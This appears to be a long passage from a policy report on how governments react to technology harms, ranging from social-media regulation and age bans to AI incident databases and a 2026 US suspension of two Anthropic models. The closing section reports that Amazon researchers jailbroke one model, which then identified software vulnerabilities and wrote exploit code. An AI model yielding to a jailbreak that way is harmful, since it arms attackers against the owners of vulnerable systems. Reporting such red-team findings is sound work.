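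There is good reason for Section 230, since a small forum that could be sued over any post would probably delete everything controversial. But Section 230 also removed much of platforms' liability, which American law usually relies on to deal with harms that no regulator has foreseen.

The second obstacle is the constitutional protection of free speech, which would remain even if Congress repealed Section 230. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display are protected expression. In 2011 it had struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. A state that wants to restrict what children see online may therefore need proof of causation, the kind of evidence that social media research has most trouble producing.

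### Cambridge Analytica and Myanmar

In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook that roughly 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules then allowed such apps to also collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Guardian reported the core of the story in December 2015, to little effect. In March 2018 The Observer and the New York Times published a former employee's account, and the story became a worldwide scandal. By then Cambridge Analytica had worked for Donald Trump's winning campaign, and many politicians were already worried about Facebook's influence on elections.

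The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019, about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The FTC has little power to fine a company for a first privacy offence, but Facebook had broken an FTC privacy order it accepted in 2012. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left Facebook's business model unchanged.

Facebook had closed apps' access to friends' data by 2015, so an emergency halt in 2018 would have achieved little. The remaining problem was the lack of a general US privacy law. A bill to create one cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. California did pass a privacy law in June 2018, because a property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version to the voters. Legislators passed theirs in about a week to keep the stricter one off the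 ballot.

The harm in Myanmar was far worse. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh and killed thousands more. Soldiers and nationalists had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was effectively the whole internet. The head of a United Nations investigation said in March 2018 that social media had played a determining role. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two people reviewing reported posts in Burmese.

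Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough in Myanmar. It hired more Burmese speakers and removed the army chief's account, but no American law followed. The victims could not vote in the United States, and Section 230 made it hard for them to sue there. Facebook's failure is one of the clearest underreactions in its history, because activists had warned the company for years and a few dozen more reviewers would have cost it almost nothing. Nobody knows how many of the killings better moderation would have prevented, but preventing even a few would have justified the expense.

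### Two fast laws

Congress could act against platforms. FOSTA, which Trump signed on 11 April 2018, removed Section 230 protection from websites that knowingly help sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a site intending to promote prostitution. The Senate passed it 97 to 2. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by people trafficked as children. The harm was specific, the victims testified, and hardly any politician wanted to defend the site.

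But the authorities seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law, using powers they already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought at least one case under the new offence in almost three years, and that no victim had won damages under the law. It also found that the trade had moved to sites abroad, which made evidence harder to get.

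FOSTA also affected many people it was not aimed at. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote because it could not risk the liability. Sex workers lost sites they had used to screen clients. In *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72% said the law had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents chose to take part and the survey had no comparison group, so these figures can't show how common the harm was. Still, sex workers had predicted both effects before the vote. Congress had good reason to act against Backpage, but a law limited to trafficking would have achieved most of what was needed with less danger to people who weren't trafficked.

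On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said fewer than 200 people watched live and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload.

Australia's parliament passed a law 20 days after the attack, without sending the bill to a committee. Platforms that fail to remove videos of murder, terrorism, torture, rape or kidnapping "expeditiously" can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover. The law covers only material recorded by the perpetrators or their accomplices, so it threatens little legitimate speech. But it could not have stopped the original broadcast, which nobody reported until it was over. Its most likely benefit is that platforms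 will remove copies faster, though Parliament never defined "expeditiously".

### The Haugen disclosures

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and the authorities in 2021. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from a survey that asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies how Instagram affected them. Facebook pointed out that for 11 of the 12 problems covered, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. A survey like this records what teenagers believe about causes, and they may be mistaken.

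The documents mattered most as evidence of what Facebook knew. Once its own researchers reported a possible harm to a large group of children, the company had a reason to test safer designs and publish the results. It paused a planned version of Instagram for children, and senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The bill would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to keep the design of their products from contributing to certain harms to minors. Critics feared that companies would suppress lawful material, such as information for gay and transgender teenagers, to avoid disputes over what counted as harmful.

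The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Almost five years after Haugen testified, the two chambers agreed that children needed more protection but still disagreed over the duty of care, the bill's central provision.

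### Slower laws in Britain and the European Union

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. Her father began speaking publicly in January 2019 about the material he had found on her accounts, and the government published its plan for a duty of care that April. Officials and academics were already working on such a law when the case became known, and her death gave them a concrete example of the harm it was meant to prevent.

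The coroner's inquest examined the cause of one death in detail, which had not happened in the American scandals. In her last six months Molly had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Changes of prime minister then stalled the bill, but it returned to Parliament in December and became the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

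The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to children, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Ofcom can also obtain a dead child's data for a coroner, a power Molly's family had campaigned for. The main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost eight years after she died.

The European Union's Digital Services Act took about three years from proposal to full application in February 2024. The largest platforms have to assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, charging X €120 million for failings that included a misleading verification badge and obstacles to researchers. Both laws suit harms with disputed causes better than FOSTA does, because a regulator can demand evidence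 and adjust the requirements. But children had little of that protection during the years it took to bring the laws into force.

### The turn to age limits

Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, largely because a 1998 American law restricts collecting data from younger children. They did little to enforce the age limit. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, examined eight services and found that many asked new users only to state their age, according to Medianet (2025).

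In 2024 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in a best-selling book, *The Anxious Generation*, that smartphones and social media had caused a mental health crisis among teenagers, and proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media. On 21 November 2024 the Australian government introduced a bill to set that limit and allowed about one day for written submissions. Parliament passed it on 29 November. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a government-commissioned study, which found that about 70% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. The figures show that exposure is common, but not how much harm an age limit would prevent.

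Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children may still watch anything a platform shows without an account.

Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions by October 2026, but only seven with bans in operation. The plans vary a good deal:

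- Turkey passed a ban for under-15s in April 2026, and the United Arab Emirates set a minimum age of 15 in June.
- France's parliament approved a ban for under-15s in July, but the country's top court blocked it on 14 August as an infringement of free expression, according to Hiru News' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026).
- Britain announced a ban for under-16s in June, to start around spring 2027.
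- Malaysia postponed its ban to January 2027, after companies declined to carry out the required checks of government identity documents.
- Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* describes.

Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s, alongside rules on safe design. Perrino sees a general preference for design rules over bans. However, an age limit is easier to explain to voters, and it avoids arguments about which posts or features are harmful because it applies to the whole account.

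### The American trials

With Congress deadlocked, plaintiffs found a way around Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned the product's design.

A Los Angeles case used the same approach against features such as autoplay and feeds that never end. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta, Facebook's parent company, was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, and Meta says teenage mental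 health "cannot be linked to a single app".

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case brought by the state. That is less than one day of Meta's revenue. The Los Angeles case may cost Meta more because thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting. If 3,000 of them ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be $18 billion. Most of that threat would disappear if the appeals court decided that endless feeds are inseparable from the posts in them.

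A jury decides whether a product injured one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager, just as a drug that injures one patient can be harmless to most. The trials do give companies a reason to remove dangerous features without a ban, as the Miami verdict did for Tesla, but verdicts can come late. Kaley was already an adult when her case was decided.

### What happened in Australia

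Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the restrictions and about three months after they began, found much smaller changes than these totals suggest.

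| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child thinks those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

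Australia has roughly 2 million children in this age group, so the fall of 10.3 percentage points means about 200,000 fewer had an account. Many of the 4.7 million accounts must have been duplicates, disused accounts or ones that children soon replaced. Perrino says more than 80% of under-16s were still using accounts, but the official figure includes children who watched without logging in or borrowed someone else's account.

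Children could usually keep an account easily. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Only 7% of children reported using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, which is unsurprising because so few had stopped using social media.

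In a separate study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) looked for a sudden change in use at age 16. They surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 when the law took effect, and compared those just below the age limit with those just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and they found no clear difference at the age limit.

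Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026) overstates this result in its headline. Barnes and colleagues sized their sample to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed one of 10 or 20. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. This is consistent with a modest effect, but the groups were small and mostly from one state.

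Both studies are much better evidence about enforcement than about whether children benefit from leaving social media, a distinction Amrit Kaur Purba made in an editorial that BMJ Group summarised. The Australian government drew a similar conclusion. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that the government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand proof of what companies had done.

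### How much harm does social media do to teenagers?

*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that found only small average associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. Researchers disagree about how small the associations are, what causes them and whether they matter.

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 355,000 American and British adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so they examined the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. That figure combined social media with television, games and other screen use.

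Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to the same surveys but looked only at social media and separated girls from boys. Their paper, *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*, reports typical associations for girls of between −0.11 and −0.24. Squaring those figures gives roughly 1% to 6% of the variation, several times the earlier estimate. The two papers largely answer different questions, and the second is closer to the question an age limit raises. But neither paper can show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls spend more time on it.

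Experiments and natural experiments help with that problem. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not, and found that its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott and colleagues, 2020) paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A more sceptical paper, Ferguson (2024), combined 27 experiments on reducing or increasing social media use and found an average effect of 0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

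These three estimates are almost identical, so much of the disagreement is about how to interpret them. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that Ferguson's average mixes very short experiments, in which people may miss their phones, with longer ones that show clearer benefits. Ferguson doubts that the experiments are good enough to show any effect, partly because participants can guess what the researchers expect. None of the three estimates comes from children under 16 using today's platforms.

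A small average effect can still matter across a whole population. Suppose 10% of teenagers have symptoms above the threshold for depression, that symptoms follow a bell curve, and that social media worsens every teenager's symptoms by 0.085 standard deviations. The share above the threshold then rises to about 11.6%, or 16 more teenagers in every 1,000. Among 2 million teenagers, that is about 32,000 extra cases. But the available studies can't yet rule out that the effect is zero, which would mean no extra cases.

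The experiments may also miss the main benefit supporters expect from a ban. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who stay, but a whole class that quits together can find other ways to keep in touch. The share of Australian children who think others are missing out is falling, which is a first sign that this could happen, although it has not yet led many of them to quit.

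American health authorities have drawn different conclusions from much the same research. The Surgeon General said in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. Later that year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences found that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Both conclusions can be true, because the Surgeon General was asking for proof of safety, as California's DMV does before it issues a permit for driverless cars, while the committee was looking for proof of harm.

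### Late, or excessive?

Defenders of age limits see them as a late but proportionate answer, because governments gave companies more than a decade to enforce their own minimum age and make their products safer for children, and the companies did little. On this view, the limits respond to a backlog of warnings, as in the friction model. The Australian government compares its law to a minimum drinking age, which is not pointless just because many teenagers evade it (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)).

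The first half of that argument is convincing. By 2021 at the latest, companies and governments had enough evidence to justify stronger age checks, private accounts by default for children, and limits on messages from strangers and on recommendations of self-harm material. Leaving these measures out for years was an underreaction. They address undisputed harms such as grooming, so they would have been worth the modest burden even if social media had no effect on the average teenager.

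Ignoring earlier warnings does not make a ban proportionate now. The unaddressed problems included privacy breaches, hate speech and terrorist videos as well as harm to children, and an age limit does nothing about most of them. It also takes social media away from the many teenagers who use it without trouble, some of whom depend on it for friends they can't find nearby. Adults have to prove their age too, which creates new stores of sensitive data. A proportionate response has to match the harm that remains and the remedies available for it.

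In the decision rule, e has so far been small for the Australian limit. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by about a twentieth, so unless the rest are using them much less, the limit can't have averted much of the harm. Most children have lost little for the same reason. Stricter enforcement would increase both the harm averted and the loss to children. Whether the benefit would grow faster than the loss depends on how much children gain when their friends leave too, which no study has yet measured.

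In November 2024, the evidence for tougher design rules was stronger than the evidence for a ban, and it was inexcusable for Australia's Parliament to spend only eight days considering a harm that had been building for ten years. The law was a poorly prepared gamble, but nobody then had good enough evidence of its downsides to call it an overreaction. Parliament did give companies a year to prepare and required an independent review, and eSafety's survey will follow the children for two years.

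Countries that copy Australia's law now can learn from results that Australia did not have. Both eSafety and Barnes and colleagues scheduled their 12-month surveys for the end of 2026. Britain planned to approve its own ban by Christmas, when the duties in its Online Safety Act were only in their second year. Waiting a few months for the surveys would have done British children little harm, especially if Ofcom used the time to enforce the protections they already had.

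## What separates the incidents that brought freezes from those that did not?

California barred Waymo from its freeways six days after an incident that hurt nobody, while Tesla's first Autopilot recall came more than seven years after an early fatal crash. The amount of harm does not determine how fast governments act, and the cases so far suggest several other explanations.

Outside the three fields, a data breach in March 2023 exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service that spring after correcting several of the violations (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026).

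The table lists the cases from fastest to slowest, by the time from the trigger to the first official response that restricted or penalised someone. Investigations and voluntary measures, such as Uber's own halt the day after its crash, don't count.

| Case | Trigger | People harmed | Time to first official act | Kind of act | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways | Cars entered a construction closure, November 2026 | None | 6 days | State barred driverless cars from freeways | In force until Waymo corrects the fault |
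| Uber test cars | Crash in Tempe, March 2018 | 1 killed | 8 days | Governor suspended testing | Uber closed its Tempe operation in May |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach, March 2023 | Users whose data leaked | About 10 days | Authority halted data processing | Service returned after about four weeks |
| Christchurch video | Attack streamed live, March 2019 | 51 killed | 20 days | Australian law on removing violent videos | Yes |
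| Cruise | Car dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | 1 injured | 22 days | State suspended driverless permits | Driverless rides never resumed |
| Face searches in New Orleans | News site exposed secret use, November 2020 | None known then | About a month | City ban | Partly repealed after 19 months |
| Cambridge Analytica | Press report, December 2015 | Up to 87 million people's data taken | 3 years 7 months | US federal fine | One-off penalty |
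| Wrongful arrests in Detroit | First known false match, March 2019 | 3 arrested | Just over 5 years | Court-enforced limits on police | In force until 2028 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Fatal crash, May 2016, then many others | 14 killed, by NHTSA's count | 7 years 7 months | Recall for a software update | Yes, but updated cars kept crashing |
| Face searches in San Francisco | Plate reader's error, March 2009 | 1 held at gunpoint | About 10 years | City ban | Yes |
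| Facebook in Myanmar | Army's campaign from August 2017 | Thousands killed | No American act | None | – |
| Children on social media in Australia | No single event | Disputed | No clear starting point | Minimum age of 16 | Yes, with weak enforcement |

### Six explanations

Having a victim the public can picture doesn't seem to determine whether an incident brings a freeze. Uber's crash killed a woman and led to one, but the deaths of equally identifiable drivers using Autopilot did not, and Waymo lost its freeway service without hurting anyone. Victims and their families may have more influence on legislation, which needs public support for months or years. Molly Russell's father and the trafficking victims who testified against Backpage helped move bills forward.

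Uber and Cruise also fit the idea that a freeze needs a single operator, because each company could stop its fleet with one instruction. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this point to contrast driverless cars with deepfakes, which are fake images, audio and video made with AI. A few companies run driverless cars under government permits. But anonymous users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority took charge of it, so nobody could recall it. Tesla could also update all its cars remotely but never halted Autopilot, so having a single operator doesn't by itself make a freeze likely.

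Regulators already had the power to stop a service in California when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, and in Italy when ChatGPT leaked data. Italy used existing data protection law to act four months after ChatGPT's launch, while the European Union, which had been drafting its AI Act since 2021, took about a year from the launch to agree on the text. But regulators don't always use their powers. California's DMV also licenses Tesla to sell cars, and it threatened to suspend that licence only after almost ten years of fatal crashes.

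Concealment made matters worse for Cruise. It is also consistent with what happened in New Orleans, where the council banned face searches a month after a news site revealed that police had used them despite years of denials. But police in other cities often failed to tell defendants about the face search that led to their arrest, and few departments had to stop searching. Waymo also lost its freeway service without hiding anything.

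Stopping a service is easier when few people will miss it. Few people relied on Uber's test cars, while a halt to Autopilot would have taken a feature away from the owners of some 2 million cars. Italy is the exception, since it cut the whole country off from ChatGPT, but only for about four weeks. New Orleans partly lifted its ban when murders rose and the police wanted the software back. The number of people who miss a service may therefore predict how long a freeze lasts better than whether one happens.

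Agreement on the cause of an incident matters less than one might expect. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests 20 months before the NTSB finished its investigation, and Australia set its age limit while researchers were still arguing about whether social media harms the average teenager. Disagreement about the cause may help explain why Autopilot crashes and the wrongful arrests did not bring freezes, since Tesla could always blame the driver and police chiefs could blame careless detectives.

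Of the six explanations, an existing power to act best fits the fast freezes. Five freezes came within about a month. The California DMV and the Italian authority ordered three of them, a governor ordered one covering tests on the state's roads, and a city council ordered one covering the city's own police. None of these officials had to wait for a national legislature or prove a defect. Still, a pattern like this is easy to find after the fact. Six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, so 12 cases leave most combinations untested, and a different theory could fit the table just as well.

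### What the incident databases add

Larger collections of incidents should help. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. Researchers have used it and similar collections to study what happens after AI failures, and their results differ greatly.

Abraham and colleagues studied 75 vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 with methods that health agencies use to track diseases from incomplete data. They picked 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. For each event, they compared the six months before with the six months after. None had a statistically significant effect, and only six were followed by a change in the expected direction.

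They suggest that companies react so quickly to a fatal crash that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. That may be true, but the test could hardly have found an effect. Seventy-five incidents over 128 months is about 3.5 every six months, and at that rate a six-month period with no incidents would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Even a measure that prevented every incident would barely be statistically significant, and probably wouldn't be after a correction for testing 17 events, so the result is not evidence that freezes fail.

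Their deepfake data cover 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the counts for search interest and for the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. A policy that TikTok adopted in August 2020 was followed by a significant fall, while later international declarations and laws had no such effect. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them.

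The conclusion is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak support for it. Recorded deepfake incidents rose slightly, averaging 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month over the following 20 months. The apparent fall came from the adjustment, which had predicted a larger rise.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. For 48 of them, editors had attached at least one report tagged as a response. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a developer or user of the system had volunteered. Harm by police and other government bodies, including wrongful arrests, had drawn almost no responses, except for Detroit's change to its rules on facial recognition searches.

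They also found that a known culprit did not make a response more likely, which seems to contradict the contrast between cars and deepfakes. One known organisation had both built and used the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes.

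The first gap could be chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if responses were spread evenly. The second is much too large to be chance, but it may have other explanations. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, just as deepfake incidents surged, and they tagged reactions from parents, campaigners and politicians as well as from those responsible.

In 2023, for example, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Police recovered no images, but parents organised, one victim lobbied Congress, and state and federal politicians promoted new laws. The database has 21 responses to this incident. There was no company to stop, so people who wanted action had to demand a law. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a known operator makes a freeze easier and the lack of one may increase the demand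 for legislation.

The share of incidents that lead to some restriction depends on which incidents are counted. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three databases and had a language model extract and classify the responses in one news article per entry. Among the 6,893 entries they classified, between 19.5% and 25.2% reported a restriction, depending on the database. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6%, and denial by the responsible party in 3.3% to 4.4%. These figures leave out almost all the entries with no reported response. When those are included, restrictions followed about 14% to 18% of incidents.

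Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, put the figure at 57.5% of 480 incidents, mostly after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. After removing scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse, which are hard to recall, they searched the reports for words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown". This method can also pick up articles in which critics only call for a shutdown.

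Both studies counted what the press reported, including promises that companies may not have kept. Neither can show whether a restriction worked. Using a single article per incident, usually the first one linked, also hides slow responses. A report from the morning after Cruise's crash could not have mentioned a suspension that came three weeks later.

Rules can also follow public attention when no disaster has happened. In an informal comparison of news coverage, Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT's launch, when coverage was unusually positive. Adding the amount of coverage to a model that already included search interest did not improve its predictions. But the tests could not establish whether attention leads to regulation or whether both rise when companies release impressive products.

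### Why incident counts mislead

Cruise is the clearest warning about these data, because anyone who relied on the AI Incident Database might have concluded that suspending its fleet had failed. The database recorded slightly more vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was 0.37 standard deviations, or roughly two incidents, and was not statistically significant. Over the same period, the collisions that Cruise reported to California's DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none.

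Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in press coverage. The DMV figures are more reliable because companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices. Across all companies, the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Cruise's cars had stopped driving, so the fall in its collisions doesn't show that the cars had become safer.

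Relying on press reports also distorts the picture of who discovers problems. Mumtaz and colleagues found that outsiders had detected 95% of the incidents in their sample. The true share is probably lower, because a company that catches and corrects its own mistake seldom makes the news. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of incidents detected internally complied with the monitoring rules in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. Some of that gap is a product of their method, because their measure of compliance included how the incident was detected.

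Counts also need a measure of exposure. California's companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat over those years, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though that could easily be chance. Even this rate is rough, because some of the incidents happened outside California. For deepfakes, nobody knows how many people use the software or how often, so Abraham and colleagues used its popularity on GitHub instead.

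Near misses are the largest gap in AI incident records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred. Researchers also disagree about when repeated failures count as one incident, so Waymo's 13 trips into closed lanes in the spring of 2026 could be counted as 13 incidents or one.

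Researchers need records of near misses to see the warnings that institutions ignored. A database built from news reports might easily have missed the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which was the best available warning of the accident at Three Mile Island.

Deaths can be hard to find in these records. The vehicle study took its severity ratings from a field about national security, where none of the 75 incidents was rated severe, although they included the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. The study also dates the Cruise dragging to January 2023 in one place, nine months too early.

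### A sample that could test the explanations

Another weakness is that most of the 12 cases in the table are famous because of what happened afterwards. Suppose companies conceal something in half of all incidents, and concealment has no effect on whether a freeze follows. Half of all freezes will still involve concealment, and each will look like a regulator punishing a cover-up. Incidents in which a company hid something and no freeze followed will rarely get into a book or report.

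A proper test would start with a list of incidents, including near misses, that somebody compiled without knowing which ones led to freezes. The best source is mandatory reports, such as the 793 California collision reports that Abraham and colleagues used. For each incident, researchers would record all six explanations from documents written before any official acted. Ideally they would not know what happened next, because a cause is easier to see as "agreed" once a regulator has acted on it. They would then follow every incident for the same period, say two years, and record separately whether a freeze came, how soon and how long it lasted.

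Such a study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten outcomes for each explanation in a statistical model, so testing six explanations would take around 60 freezes. If one incident in 100 leads to a freeze, researchers would have to list about 6,000 incidents to find that many. They could save most of the work by comparing all 60 freezes with a random sample of, say, 240 incidents that didn't lead to one, as epidemiologists do with rare diseases. To find 60 freezes, they would probably still have to combine several technologies, including medicines or aircraft, where regulators have kept better records for longer.

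Comparing places would help separate possible causes that usually occur together. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in both Arizona and California. The software was the same, and the same company answered the regulators' questions. With enough pairs like this, in which the fault is the same but the regulators' powers differ, researchers could check whether those powers make a freeze more likely.

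## Was the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest models an overreaction?

Most of the fastest freezes so far came from officials who clearly had the power to stop the service. In June 2026 the US government had no law for taking an AI model off the market, but it used export controls, which normally limit what American companies sell abroad, to force two Anthropic models offline three days after their release. It lifted the order after 18 days.

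### Three days on the market

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. That ability is useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but if its safeguards detected a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) explain in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

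Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

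The government and Anthropic disagree about the morning of 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both accounts. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

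### Why an export order?

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Officials who wanted to stop a model already on sale had to find the authority elsewhere.

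Export law offered a quick way to do it. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter takes effect at once, without a public rule, and violating it can bring criminal penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had to approve the letter to Anthropic, S&P Global (2026) reported.

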